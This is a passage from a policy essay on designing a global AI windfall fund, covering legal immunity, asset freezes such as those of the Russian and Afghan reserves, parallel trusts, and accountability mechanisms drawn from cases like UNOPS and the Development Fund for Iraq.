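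A flat cap also harms honest grant-making. Roughly a tenth of the world's poorest people live in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and a 5% limit would hold them to about half their fair share. The fund could instead set each country's cap at, say, one and a half times its share of the world's poorest people. The chair would then have a reason to exaggerate poverty at home, so the figures should come from a body outside the fund.

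## Immunity, host countries and the risk of seizure

A country cap limits how much a corrupt chair could divert, but a court or government could take the corpus itself. There are four main ways this could happen:

| Threat | Who acts | Example | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit | A creditor or other claimant, through a court | A contractor wins a case and asks the court for the fund's bank balance | Immunity |
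| Freeze | A government with power over the assets or whoever holds them | Western governments immobilised Russia's reserves in 2022 | Keeping assets in countries that are unlikely to act together |
| Nationalisation | A government that takes ownership | Egypt put most charitable waqfs under a ministry | Constitutional rights and investment treaties |
| Broken agreement | A government that had accepted the fund's rules | Chad rewrote its oil revenue law in 2005 | Keeping capital out of that government's reach |

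### What immunity covers

Immunity from suit stops a court from hearing a case against an institution, while immunity from execution stops it from taking the institution's property to pay a judgment. An institution can give up one and keep the other. If the fund's landlord in Geneva claimed $2 million in rent, the fund could let a Swiss court decide whether it owed the money without letting the court seize its shares.

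A treaty organisation usually gets both kinds of immunity from its founding treaty. An agreement with the host country then settles details such as taxes, visas and when police may enter the building. For a foundation, the host agreement may be the only source of immunity.

A host agreement binds only the host country. A Swiss agreement would protect the fund's property in Switzerland, but a judge in New York could ignore it. The fund would therefore need legal protection in every country where it kept substantial assets, and a widely ratified treaty is the simplest way to get that.

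### Who can still sue?

Farmers, fishermen and villagers in Gujarat, India, sued the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies. They said a nearby power plant that the IFC had helped pay for had polluted their surroundings (Crowell & Moring, *Supreme Court Limits the Immunity of International Organizations*, 2019).

A 1945 American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. Governments had almost complete immunity then, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them over commercial activities. In *Jam v. IFC*, the Supreme Court decided by seven votes to one that international organisations get only the immunity that governments have now. Perkins and Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, note that the ruling overturned decades of precedent.

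Claimants still faced obstacles after the ruling. The law firm Freshfields (2019) points out that development loans may not count as commercial, that a claim needs a sufficient link to the United States, and that an organisation's charter can still give it broader immunity. The villagers later lost in the lower courts, which found that their case was mainly about conduct in India.

If an AI fund relied on the 1945 law, its investments would probably be more exposed to lawsuits than its grants. A New York broker could sue over an unpaid bill, because trading shares is an ordinary commercial activity. A Kenyan farmer whose land was flooded by a project the fund paid for would face the same difficulty as the villagers in Gujarat, even though the fund is meant to help people like her.

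#### The two programmers in Darmstadt

Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy, two British programmers, began working at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany in 1977, under contracts with outside companies. When the work ended in 1990, they argued in a German labour court that a law on temporary workers had made them the agency's employees. The agency claimed immunity, and the German courts refused to hear the case. The two men then complained that Germany had denied them access to a court.

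In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found no violation. It accepted that immunity protects organisations from interference by individual governments, but considered it important whether the two programmers had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights. They could have gone to the European Space Agency's independent appeals board or sought damages from the companies that had hired them out.

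A person who has no other way to bring a claim has a stronger argument against immunity, but may still lose. In 2013 the same court upheld the UN's immunity against relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, even though they had no alternative. National courts are sometimes stricter. In 2009 Belgium's highest court upheld a ruling that let a former employee sue the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal appeals body was not independent enough. A good complaints procedure would therefore help the fund keep its immunity.

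The space agency's rules required its governing council to waive immunity if immunity would obstruct justice and a waiver would not harm the agency. The council considered the programmers' case in 1992 and refused to grant a waiver. An AI fund should let someone independent decide whether to waive its immunity.

The agency's predecessor had also agreed that German courts could hear some staff disputes, but the Darmstadt court held that this promise did not bind the new agency. If the fund started as a foundation and later became a treaty organisation, the treaty should say that the foundation's promises to claimants still apply.

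### Russia's reserves in Europe

Immunity did not stop Western governments from immobilising about €290 billion of Russian funds after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *The Euroclear Saga* (Balliauw, 2026) reports that Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels, held about €185 billion of the Russian central bank's investments. Russia still owns the assets, but it cannot sell them, move them or collect the income.

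As bonds pay interest and mature, the money accumulates as cash on Euroclear's balance sheet. Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) put sanctioned Russian assets at €202 billion of its bank's €241 billion balance sheet. Euroclear earns interest on the cash and pays much of the profit to the EU, which had received about €6.6 billion by mid-July.

European governments have been much more cautious about the principal. In December 2025 they made the freeze indefinite, partly to reassure Belgium about a plan to use the assets to fund a loan of up to €165 billion to Ukraine, as The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Belgium still objected. Under Belgium's 1989 investment treaty with the Soviet Union, Russia could ask arbitrators for compensation, and Belgium feared having to pay. That risk contributed to the EU's decision to borrow €90 billion jointly instead, according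 to IISD's *1989 Investment Treaty Complicates EU Plans to Use Russian Assets*.

The dispute was still unresolved in late 2026:

- **In Russia.** The central bank won its case against Euroclear in a Moscow court in May. Euroclear lost its appeal in July, but does not recognise the court's authority.
- **In Belgium.** Kommersant's *Echos* (2026) reports that the EU changed its rules in July so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. In November the Russian central bank was suing in Brussels for Euroclear's documents about its contacts with EU institutions.
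- **Among EU governments.** Liboreiro (2026), in *Could an EU custodian break the long deadlock on the Russian assets?*, describes a proposal to move the assets to a custodian owned by the EU, so that Belgium would no longer be the obvious target. A summit on 27 November failed to agree even on a separate €45 billion loan to Ukraine, according to Eyal (2026), in *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*.

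An AI fund is much less likely than a country at war to have its assets frozen. But Russia's experience shows that spreading assets among countries allied with one another gives little protection, because the Western governments acted together. About half of Russia's reserves escaped the freeze, mostly gold stored at home and assets in yuan. The 1989 investment treaty also shows that such treaties can help protect an owner's principal even when the governments holding it are very hostile to the owner.

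#### Where is a share kept?

An investor can lose access to securities when an intermediary is sanctioned. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026* (2026) explains that much of the Russian-held wealth at Euroclear passes through Russia's securities depository, whose assets the EU has frozen. In June 2026, the EU's highest court upheld the depository's place on the sanctions list.

A fund in Geneva that owned shares in a listed American AI company would usually depend on several governments:

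| Link in the chain | Example | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| The fund | A Swiss foundation | Switzerland |
| Its custodian | A bank in Singapore | Singapore |
| The central depository | The Depository Trust Company in New York | The United States |
| The company | A Delaware corporation | The United States |

Moving the shares to a different custodian would change only the second row. Delaware law treats shares in Delaware companies as located in Delaware for ownership purposes, wherever the owner lives. The fund should therefore count its exposure to each government across the whole chain, not just by its custodian's location.

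### Afghanistan's reserves in Switzerland

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The United States froze it. Families of people killed on September 11, who had won judgments against the Taliban, then tried to claim the money.

According to Alliance Sud, a Swiss development group, President Biden proposed moving half of the Afghan central bank's frozen reserves abroad to keep them from the claims of September 11 victims' families. That $3.5 billion went into an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, managed by a new foundation in Geneva, the Afghan Fund. In 2023 an American judge rejected the families' claim to the other half, partly because the central bank had immunity. Immunity helped protect that money from creditors, but it did not end the freeze.

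The Swiss foundation has looked after the capital well. The Afghan Fund (2026) reported financial assets of $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, about $170 million more than a year earlier. But Swissinfo's *Why Afghanistan’s reserves remain stuck in Switzerland* reported that the foundation had disbursed nothing in more than two years, although the money was worth about a quarter of Afghanistan's yearly output.

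The American government argued that returning money to the central bank before it met certain conditions would put the assets at "unacceptable risk", Dawn reported. The central bank objected to any use of the reserves for unrelated goals. In November 2026 the Taliban's economy minister was still asking the UN to help release frozen reserves, according to *Hanif urges UNAMA to help lift sanctions, release Afghanistan’s frozen reserves* (Pajhwok Afghan News, 2026).

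The American concern was reasonable, because the Taliban might have diverted the money. But a fund also fails its beneficiaries if its money stays safe and never reaches them. The alternative payment route in an AI fund's rules should therefore open automatically after a set period, perhaps a year.

### Chad's oil revenue agreement

In the late 1990s Chad needed the World Bank's support for a pipeline to carry its oil through Cameroon to the sea. Oil companies wanted the Bank involved because Chad was a risky place to invest. In return, Chad passed a law in 1999 that controlled how it could use the main oil revenues:

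- The companies paid royalties and dividends into an account at Citibank in London.
- A tenth of the money went into savings for future generations.
- Most of the rest had to pay for priorities such as health, education and rural development.
- A committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

The oil began to flow in 2003. In December 2005 Chad's parliament abolished the savings fund, which held only about $36 million. It also added security to the list of priorities and raised the share the government could spend freely from 15% to 30%.

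The World Bank suspended about $124 million in loans in January 2006, and the London account was soon blocked. Chad threatened to stop oil production. That July, in a new agreement with the Bank, Chad promised to spend 70% of its budget on programmes to reduce poverty. The Bank concluded that Chad was not keeping this promise either. In September 2008 Chad repaid its remaining $65.7 million of pipeline loans early, and the Bank ended its involvement.

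The controls had failed to direct the oil money reliably to poor people, and military spending had risen sharply. Chad's government faced an emergency, since rebels attacked the capital in 2006 and 2008. But the more basic problem was that the Bank had less bargaining power once the pipeline was built. By 2008 Chad was earning more than $1 billion a year from oil, so losing the Bank's loans was no longer much of a threat.

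A government that promised money to an AI fund could be tempted in the same way. Suppose it agreed to pay a tenth of its AI tax revenue and left a $5 billion deposit that it would lose if it stopped paying. The deposit would equal two and a half years of payments if the revenue were $20 billion a year, but only about five weeks of payments if the revenue grew to $500 billion. The required deposit should therefore grow with the payments.

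The World Bank's dispute with Chad also suggests that a fund can protect money it has received better than money it is owed. The Bank could block an account in London, but it could not make Chad produce oil or spend the proceeds well.

### What the United States could block

The companies most likely to owe money to an AI fund are incorporated in a few countries, above all the United States. Suppose a Delaware AI company promised $20 billion of its shares to a fund in Geneva. The American government could interfere at several points:

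1. **Before the transfer.** A committee of federal agencies reviews some foreign investments for risks to national security, and the president can block them.
2. **While the fund owns the shares.** After declaring an emergency under a 1977 law, the president can freeze property in which foreigners have an interest.
3. **When the fund receives or spends money.** The government can forbid the company to pay dividends to the fund, or American banks to handle the fund's dollars.

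A freeze might be worse for the fund than nationalisation. The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property, and this can protect foreign owners too. But American courts have generally held that freezing property under sanctions is not a taking. The fund could therefore own $20 billion of frozen shares for years without receiving any income or compensation.

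Payments from the fund could also expose the banks that handle them to US penalties, because a fund for everyone would include people in Iran and Cuba. The founders should seek a licence from the US Treasury before paying anyone in those countries.

A foreign institution that voted on when American companies could release new models would also look a lot like the "global governance" of AI that the White House science adviser opposed at the UN Security Council in September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

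The United States would probably more readily accept a fund that had no board seats, no access to technical secrets and no say in company decisions. Its investment reviews already treat many passive stakes more leniently. The founders therefore face a difficult choice, because a separate panel voting on safety might reduce the danger from AI but make an asset freeze more likely. If the US government objected, the fund could offer to give up its votes on individual model releases and keep those that protect its stake.

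Selling most of the AI shares and buying a broad portfolio would also reduce American control, but only partly, because American companies dominate such portfolios too. The fund could at least keep its safe reserve of two or three years' payments outside the United States and in several currencies, so that a freeze would not immediately stop payments everywhere.

### Would several parallel trusts be safer?

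O'Keefe and colleagues suggest creating several Windfall Trusts in different countries. If a government took control of one trust or its money, the company would stop paying that trust and the founders could create a replacement. For a related grant-making fund, the report recommends basing managers in countries that have strong courts, respect for contracts and adequate defence forces, and that are unlikely to coordinate with other hosts. The same criteria would suit the trusts. The last criterion seems especially important after the Russian freeze, and it rules out putting every trust in the EU.

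Suppose each trust has a 1% chance of capture each year, independently of the others:

| Over 30 years | One trust | Four equal trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing all of them | 26% | 0.5% |
| Chance of losing at least one | 26% | 70% |
| Average share of the original capital lost | 26% | 26% |

Splitting the money makes a total loss very unlikely but does not reduce the average loss of capital. Diverting payments protects only money that has not yet arrived. If all four trusts held American shares through the same New York depository, one US government order could freeze all of those shares, so the 0.5% figure would be much too low.

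The table also shows that the founders should expect a dispute about capture at some point. They would have to decide who settles it.

#### Who decides that a trust is captured?

The company that pays in could act quickly, but it might accuse an honest trust that was suing it for a missed payment. The other trusts would have a financial motive to expel one. If a company split $40 billion a year equally among four trusts, expelling one and dividing its money would give each of the others an extra $3.3 billion a year. The government that captured the trust might also control the host country's courts.

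The Afghan reserves are a precedent for letting a powerful government decide who controls the money. The United States judged that Afghanistan's central bank could not safely receive the reserves and helped set up another institution, the Afghan Fund, to hold half of them. The American and Swiss governments have representatives on its board. Whatever the merits of that decision, a fund for everyone should not let one government decide both who loses control of the money and who gains it.

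An arbitration panel based outside all the host countries seems the least bad choice. Several independent bodies could choose its members before any dispute began. But arbitration takes months, while a government can take over a trust in a day, so the rules would need a faster first step:

1. The trust's auditor, or any two other trusts, reports one of a short list of events, such as a decree replacing the trustees or an order to lend to the government.
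2. The company immediately sends the trust's share of new payments to a neutral account. It still has to pay the full amount.
3. The panel hears from the trust and rules within 90 days. If it does not rule in time, payments to the trust resume.
4. If the panel finds that the trust is captured, the money goes to a replacement trust with the same beneficiaries. Otherwise the original trust receives it with interest.

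If the trust were due to receive $10 billion a year, about $2.5 billion would build up in the neutral account over 90 days. The account should keep making the trust's normal payments to people, so that they do not suffer during the dispute.

The main protection against misuse is that nobody gains money from making an accusation, since the company saves nothing and the other trusts receive nothing extra. A narrow list of events also stops governments from calling a trust captured merely because they dislike its grants. But a government could avoid the list by pressing for friendly trustees over many years. The panel should therefore also be able to investigate gradual capture if an auditor presents evidence, but without suspending payments first.

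Libya's sovereign wealth fund offers some evidence that a neutral manager can work. When rival boards both claimed to run it, an English court appointed receivers in 2015 to handle its lawsuits against two banks. One, Société Générale, settled in 2017 for €963 million. The dispute over who was in charge did not stop the fund from recovering money, though running a lawsuit is much simpler than running a trust.

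Parallel trusts would offer little protection if the American government forbade a company to pay any of them. The contract could require the company to pay an American trust for the same beneficiaries until the ban ended. American courts and lawmakers would control that trust, but the company could not return the money to its shareholders.

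## Holding the institution to account

The more protection the fund has from courts and governments, the harder it is for anyone to correct its managers. The founders would need other ways to hold managers accountable, and each should specify who answers to whom, by what standard and with what consequences.

Suppose the chief executive puts $2 billion of the fund's money into her brother's company. In a well-designed fund, she would have to answer to the board under a written rule on conflicts of interest, and she could be dismissed and ordered to repay the money. A board that could question her but not dismiss her could do little more than object to the investment.

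Transparency only means that people can see what the fund does. If the fund listed a purchase on its website, someone in Lagos could read about it, but nobody would have to answer her questions. Control is the power to decide in advance. A finance minister who approves every purchase controls the fund, yet he may answer to nobody outside his own country. Managers who choose investments without such approval can still be accountable if they have to justify their choices afterwards.

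### What each watchdog can compel

| Watchdog | What it can do | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Refuse to approve the accounts | Make anyone repay money |
| Inspector general | Demand documents, question staff and publish findings | Dismiss managers or recover losses |
| Complaints body | Investigate harm and recommend a remedy | Stop a project or award compensation |
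| Assembly with a power of removal | Dismiss board members | Bring back lost money |
| Court or tribunal | Order repayment or cancel a decision | Act before someone sues, or collect from people who have nothing |

An auditor mainly checks whether the accounts are accurate, so a fund can lose half its money and still get a clean report if it records the loss correctly.

An inspector general looks for fraud and waste. At the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, the inspector reports to the board instead of the executive director, and publishes the findings. In 2013 the inspector reported that two makers of mosquito nets had paid about $410,000 in commissions to Cambodian health officials, and the Global Fund suspended its contracts with both companies. If a country does not repay misused money, the Global Fund can cut its next grant by two dollars for every dollar still owed.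 This puts pressure on the government to repay, but the cut may harm patients.

Publishing bad news can also hurt an honest institution. Germany suspended its payments to the Global Fund in January 2011, after press reports that the Global Fund's inspector had found about $34 million misused, or about 0.3% of what it had paid out. In November 2012 the board dismissed the inspector, calling his work unsatisfactory. Even if the board was right, later inspectors had a reason to worry about displeasing it. An AI fund's inspector should serve one long term, and the board should need the assembly's consent to end it early.

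#### Complaints from people the fund has harmed

The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993 to hear complaints from people who say a Bank project has harmed them. Any two affected people can file a complaint. The Panel investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies and reports to the Bank's directors, who decide what to do. By 2018 it had received about 130 complaints and fully investigated roughly a quarter of them.

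The first case before the World Bank's Inspection Panel, in 1994, concerned the Arun III dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project the next year. In Uganda, villagers complained that workers on a Bank-financed road had sexually abused girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in December 2015, before the Panel had finished investigating, and later supported programmes for victims. But cancelling a project doesn't compensate the people it harmed, and it can leave a village with an unfinished road.

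The Green Climate Fund's Independent Redress Mechanism also makes recommendations to a board. In case C-0006, Indigenous and Afro-descendant people in Nicaragua complained in June 2021 about a forest project that was due to receive $64 million. They said that nobody had properly consulted them and that the project could worsen violence by settlers on their land. The case ended with the fund withdrawing from the project in March 2024, almost three years after the complaint.

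An AI fund could improve on both bodies by setting aside perhaps 1% of each project's budget for compensation and letting the complaints body pay small claims without the board's approval. The complaints body should also be able to pause new payments to a project for up to 90 days if people face serious harm.

#### Removing board members

If governments could dismiss board members at will, they would control the board despite the single fixed terms meant to protect its independence. The assembly should be able to remove a member only for listed kinds of misconduct, after an independent finding and a chance for the member to reply. Requiring a two-thirds vote would make removal difficult enough to discourage political purges. While a case is pending, the inspector should be able to suspend the member's access to the fund's money for a few weeks, because money can be stolen quickly.

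### How UNOPS lost nearly $60 million

The UN Office for Project Services (UNOPS), which runs building projects and buys supplies for other organisations, lent $58.8 million to one group of companies and lost most of it, even though it had auditors, investigators and a supervisory board. KPMG's *Third-party review of effectiveness of the UNOPS oversight mechanisms* (2022) describes how UNOPS's leaders wanted to turn a little-known service agency into an investor. The agency's reserves grew from $159 million in 2017 to $360 million in 2021. Auditors and member states had suggested other uses for the money, according to Devex, a news site on international development.

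| Date of approval | Loan | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | $8.8 million | A wind farm in Mexico |
| March 2019 | $15 million | Housing in Kenya, Ghana, India, and Antigua and Barbuda |
| March 2019 | $15 million | Renewable energy |
| October 2019 | $20 million | Housing in Pakistan |

All the borrowers belonged to a single group of companies linked to one British businessman, although UNOPS's leaders had presented the loans as diversified because the projects were in several countries. KPMG's total of $59.7 million apparently includes a $0.9 million advance for the wind farm. UNOPS also paid $3.3 million in grants to an ocean-awareness campaign associated with the businessman's family.

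#### The checks that failed

The agency's deputy head, Vitaly Vanshelboim, proposed the loans, sat on the committee that reviewed them, and signed the contracts. Apart from the agency's head, everyone else on the committee reported to him, and none of them was an investment professional. KPMG found no sign that the committee had received the financial model for the $35 million of housing loans.

Members raised concerns about relying on one partner and lending without collateral. By March 2019 they also knew about the family connection to the ocean campaign. They endorsed the loans anyway, partly because they saw their role as advisory. People KPMG interviewed said they feared that challenging the leadership would damage their careers.

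A whistleblower complained in early 2019, before UNOPS approved the largest loans. The UN's central investigators passed the complaint to UNOPS's own investigators, who had no authority to investigate the deputy head, so nobody investigated it at the time. UNOPS's investigators later examined the companies and the campaign, but did not finish until August and October 2021.

The governments on UNOPS's Executive Board encouraged the move into investing without setting targets for it, and management did not fully inform them of the risks. UNOPS's audit committee advised the agency's head instead of supervising her. The contracts also gave little protection, since UNOPS paid out the full $30 million soon after signing the March 2019 agreements.

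#### The losses and who answered for them

The borrowers defaulted in April 2022. UNOPS had publicly committed to 1.3 million homes in seven countries, but its chief financial officer later testified that "not even a single house was built". The companies had repaid $6.2 million by the time of KPMG's review.

The agency's head, Grete Faremo, resigned in 2022, and the UN dismissed Vanshelboim in January 2023, according to ABC News' *UN tribunal orders ex-official to repay $58.8 million lost in bad deals*. The Secretary-General had concluded that Vanshelboim and his family received at least $3.1 million in undisclosed benefits from the businessman. Vanshelboim admitted accepting an interest-free loan facility and a tennis sponsorship for his son, but disputed some amounts.

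In *Vanshelboim v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024), the United Nations Dispute Tribunal found that Vanshelboim had committed fraud by leading UNOPS into these deals while hiding his interests. It rejected his arguments that the decisions were collective and that UNOPS caused the losses by withdrawing too early, and held him liable for $58.8 million. The UN had demanded $63.6 million, but that included interest it would never have earned if it had refused the loans.

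His appeal was still undecided in October 2025, when the United Nations Appeals Tribunal (2025) referred it to a full bench. That month a Spanish court ordered his extradition to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of taking at least $2 million in bribes (Reuters, *Spanish court orders ex-UN official extradited to US in bribery case*, 2025). The UN can withhold his pension paperwork, but it seems very unlikely to recover $58.8 million from one former employee.

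#### What UNOPS has changed

UNOPS suspended the investment programme in 2022 and drew up a plan with 43 recommendations. In 2025 it reported that it had completed 36 of them. It has also written a new accountability framework. UNOPS says three recommendations from auditors about recovering the money will take until 2027.

UNOPS received a clean audit opinion for 2023, although most of the money was still missing. Its board gets regular updates on the recovery in closed sessions, according to UNOPS's *Management response to the comments in the Report of the Advisory Committee*. This secrecy may help the lawyers, but it prevents the public from judging their progress. Chris Lu, a former American ambassador to the UN for management and reform, said that the scandal had exposed weaknesses across the UN that had still not been comprehensively corrected three years later (Lynch, 2025, *Former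 UN official awaits extradition to US on bribery charge*).

An AI fund could prevent much of this fairly cheaply. A 5% limit on lending to any borrower and its affiliates would have capped the loans at $18 million, even when measured against UNOPS's larger 2021 reserves. The inspector should have authority over everyone, including the chief executive, and complaints about the inspector should go to an outside body. The person who proposes an investment should never help approve it. Under these rules, a dishonest manager would have to deceive or recruit people who do not work for him, though some hidden payments would still get through.

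### The Development Fund for Iraq

In Iraq, outside auditors reported serious problems to a monitoring board that could do little about them. After the 2003 invasion, the UN Security Council backed a Development Fund for Iraq, which received most of the country's oil export revenue and some of its frozen assets. The money was for the Iraqi people, but the American-led Coalition Provisional Authority decided how to spend it. An International Advisory and Monitoring Board, with members from the UN, the IMF, the World Bank and an Arab development fund, oversaw the audits.

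The monitoring board first met in December 2003 and approved an auditor the following spring. The first audit reports came out in July 2004. The Authority, which should have answered for the spending, had handed power to an Iraqi government and dissolved itself a few weeks earlier.

The auditors found poor bookkeeping and contracts awarded without competition. Iraq also lacked working meters for its oil exports, so nobody could be sure that all the revenue had reached the fund. In January 2005 an American inspector general separately reported that the Authority had lacked adequate controls over $8.8 billion it had given to Iraqi ministries. Nobody could show where all of that money went, though this did not mean that it had been stolen.

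When the monitoring board asked for American audits of a large contract with a subsidiary of Halliburton, an oil services company, it received copies with important passages blacked out. It later recommended that the United States repay the fund for any charges the contractor could not justify. In 2006 the US Army decided to pay the contractor all but about $10 million of the $263 million that military auditors had questioned. The board had no power to overrule the Army. The oil meters were still incomplete when the board's work ended in 2011.

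An AI fund should appoint its auditors before it receives any money. The custodian bank could also enforce the audit timetable. For example, if an audit were more than six months late, the bank would stop releasing money for new investments and grants but keep making regular payments to people.

### The Santiago Principles

Sovereign wealth funds already have an international code of conduct, the 24 Santiago Principles. Governments that own such funds agreed on them in 2008, when Western countries were worried that foreign state funds might invest for political reasons. The principles cover a fund's legal basis, governance and risk management. *State Capital, Strategic Mandates, and the Santiago Principles* (2026), from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, stresses that they do not prescribe what a fund should invest in.

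The Santiago Principles, a code for sovereign wealth funds, are voluntary. Members of the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds assess themselves and publish the results, and no court or regulator penalises a fund that falls short. Outside organisations also score funds, including Global SWF, a research company that asks 25 yes-or-no questions about governance, sustainability and resilience. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund scored 96% in 2024 and 100% in 2025. Its chairman is the crown prince and prime minister, and the perfect score does not mean that anyone in the country could dismiss him for misusing the money.

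Angola's fund shows more clearly that a high transparency score does not rule out conflicts of interest. In 2015 it scored eight out of ten on a widely used transparency index, while the president's son ran it and a business associate's firm managed most of its money. The fund regained control of about $3 billion from that firm only after the country had a new president.

A government can also avoid the Santiago Principles by creating a separate institution. South Korea promised $350 billion of strategic investment in the United States, and its parliament approved a new corporation to manage it. The finance ministry said that if the country used its existing sovereign wealth fund, it would have to comply with the principles, which might not suit such investments. IFSWF disagrees, and points out that several members already have strategic aims. It also warns that the new corporation may escape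 regular parliamentary budget review.

The principles would still be a useful checklist for the founders of an AI fund. They should write the relevant ones into the treaty or deed, along with provisions for an outside reviewer and a penalty for breaking them. For example, if the fund missed two annual reports in a row, the assembly would have to vote on replacing the chair.

### Who could sue?

A court can order repayment only if someone has standing, the right to bring a case. If billions of beneficiaries all had standing, they could bring too many trivial cases and still too few serious ones.

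If dishonest managers cost the fund $5 billion, the loss would be about 60 cents for each of 8.3 billion people, so no ordinary beneficiary would have a financial reason to hire a lawyer. But if one person in a million sued each year for any reason, the fund would face 8,300 cases. Defending them at $50,000 each would cost $415 million a year, nearly 3% of what a $488 billion fund could pay out annually at a 3% spending rate.

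| Who could sue | Main advantage | Main weakness in a worldwide fund |
|---|---|---|
| An attorney general | Public lawyers with no fee to earn from the case | Answers to one country |
| Any beneficiary | Needs no official's permission | Tiny losses and a huge number of possible cases |
| A member state | Can afford a long case | May sue, or stay silent, for political reasons |
| A contracted monitor | Has the expertise and time to look for wrongdoing | May go easy on whoever pays it |

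Attorneys general can be effective at holding an institution to account, as OpenAI's restructuring suggests, but an English attorney general might not spend British taxpayers' money on a case that mainly concerned farmers in Bangladesh. If the fund consisted of trusts in several countries, their attorneys general might also disagree about what its purpose required.

Beneficiaries need the right to sue over their own payments. A woman in Malawi whose payment never arrived has suffered a real loss, and her case should be cheap to decide. For complaints about the fund's management, the founders could require perhaps 1,000 complainants from at least three countries. This would block most complaints driven by personal grudges, but a government or a well-funded campaign could easily find 1,000 people, so a judge should also be able to reject weak cases early.

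States have the money to sue but often the wrong incentives. If the fund improperly gave $1 billion to one government, that government would not object, and others might keep quiet in the hope of similar treatment. A hostile government could also use lawsuits to punish the fund for an investment it disliked. Letting states sue only for breaches of the fund's written rules, and making them pay the costs if they lost, would discourage some of these lawsuits.

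#### Geoffrey Manne's hired monitor

In 1999, the American legal scholar Geoffrey Manne proposed another solution for charities. State attorneys general had few staff to watch charities, while donors and beneficiaries usually had no right to sue. Under Manne's plan, a charity would sign a contract giving a private monitoring company access to the charity's records and the right to sue its directors. Monitors would compete for business, and a charity could attract donors by hiring a strict one. The law would have to recognise the monitor's right to sue.

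At UNOPS, such a monitor could have taken up the 2019 whistleblower complaint even though internal investigators had no authority over the deputy head. It would still have needed to hear about the complaint and be willing to anger its client.

Deciding how to pay the monitor is the hardest part of the plan. A monitor on a flat fee earns the same however thoroughly it investigates, and may avoid disputes that could jeopardize its next contract. If it instead kept 1% of whatever it recovered, recovering $5 billion would earn it $50 million. But it would earn nothing for preventing a theft, and might threaten weak lawsuits to get a settlement.

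American law already rewards outsiders for similar work. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that has defrauded the federal government and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. People filed 979 of these suits in the 2024 fiscal year. The Justice Department can take over a case or ask the court to dismiss it, which helps filter out bad ones. Many who sue are insiders who saw the fraud themselves, so an outside monitor with no access to documents would probably do worse.

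An AI fund's monitor could earn a fixed fee plus a small share of the money its lawsuits recover. The heads of several national audit offices could choose the monitor for a single five-year term and pay it from a budget that the fund's board cannot cut. If the monitor lost a case that a judge considered frivolous, it would pay the fund's costs. Others should keep their rights to sue, because one company is fairly easy to bribe.

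### One tribunal instead of many courts

Even reasonable lawsuits could produce conflicting judgments against the fund. A court in Lagos might order it to pay the poorest people first, while a court in Zurich might rule that its deed requires equal payments. Each court could threaten the fund's assets in its jurisdiction.

The founders could instead send all disputes about the fund's management to a single arbitral tribunal. More than 170 states belong to the New York Convention of 1958, which generally requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The tribunal could also publish its reasoning and build up a consistent set of rulings.

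Arbitration normally requires consent, and the fund's billions of beneficiaries will not have signed an arbitration agreement. Laws in Florida and the Bahamas can make a trust's arbitration clause binding on beneficiaries, but other jurisdictions may not accept this. A treaty could oblige member states to send cases to the tribunal, though courts in non-member states could still hear them.

The Court of Arbitration for Sport, in Switzerland, shows how far a worldwide tribunal can go without full consent. It handles around 900 cases a year, and many athletes have to accept its authority if they want to compete. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the German speed skater Claudia Pechstein should have had a public hearing, because she had no real choice about arbitration. In 2025 the EU's highest court held that courts in EU countries must be able to check sports awards against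 the EU's basic legal rules. An AI fund's tribunal would probably face similar limits, so it would reduce conflicting judgments but not eliminate them.

The tribunal would need two procedures. A claim for a missing $40 payment should go through a free online process in the person's own language and be decided within weeks. A panel of judges should hear cases about the fund's management in public. The tribunal would announce such a case widely and let other beneficiaries make arguments, because the ruling would bind everyone. A lawyer paid by the tribunal should represent people who cannot afford one.

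The board should have no part in choosing the tribunal's judges, and a national court in the country where the tribunal has its seat should be able to cancel a ruling on grounds of bribery or an unfair hearing. The tribunal should have no authority over crimes. If a manager took bribes, the fund should waive any immunity the manager has and leave the case to prosecutors and an ordinary criminal court.
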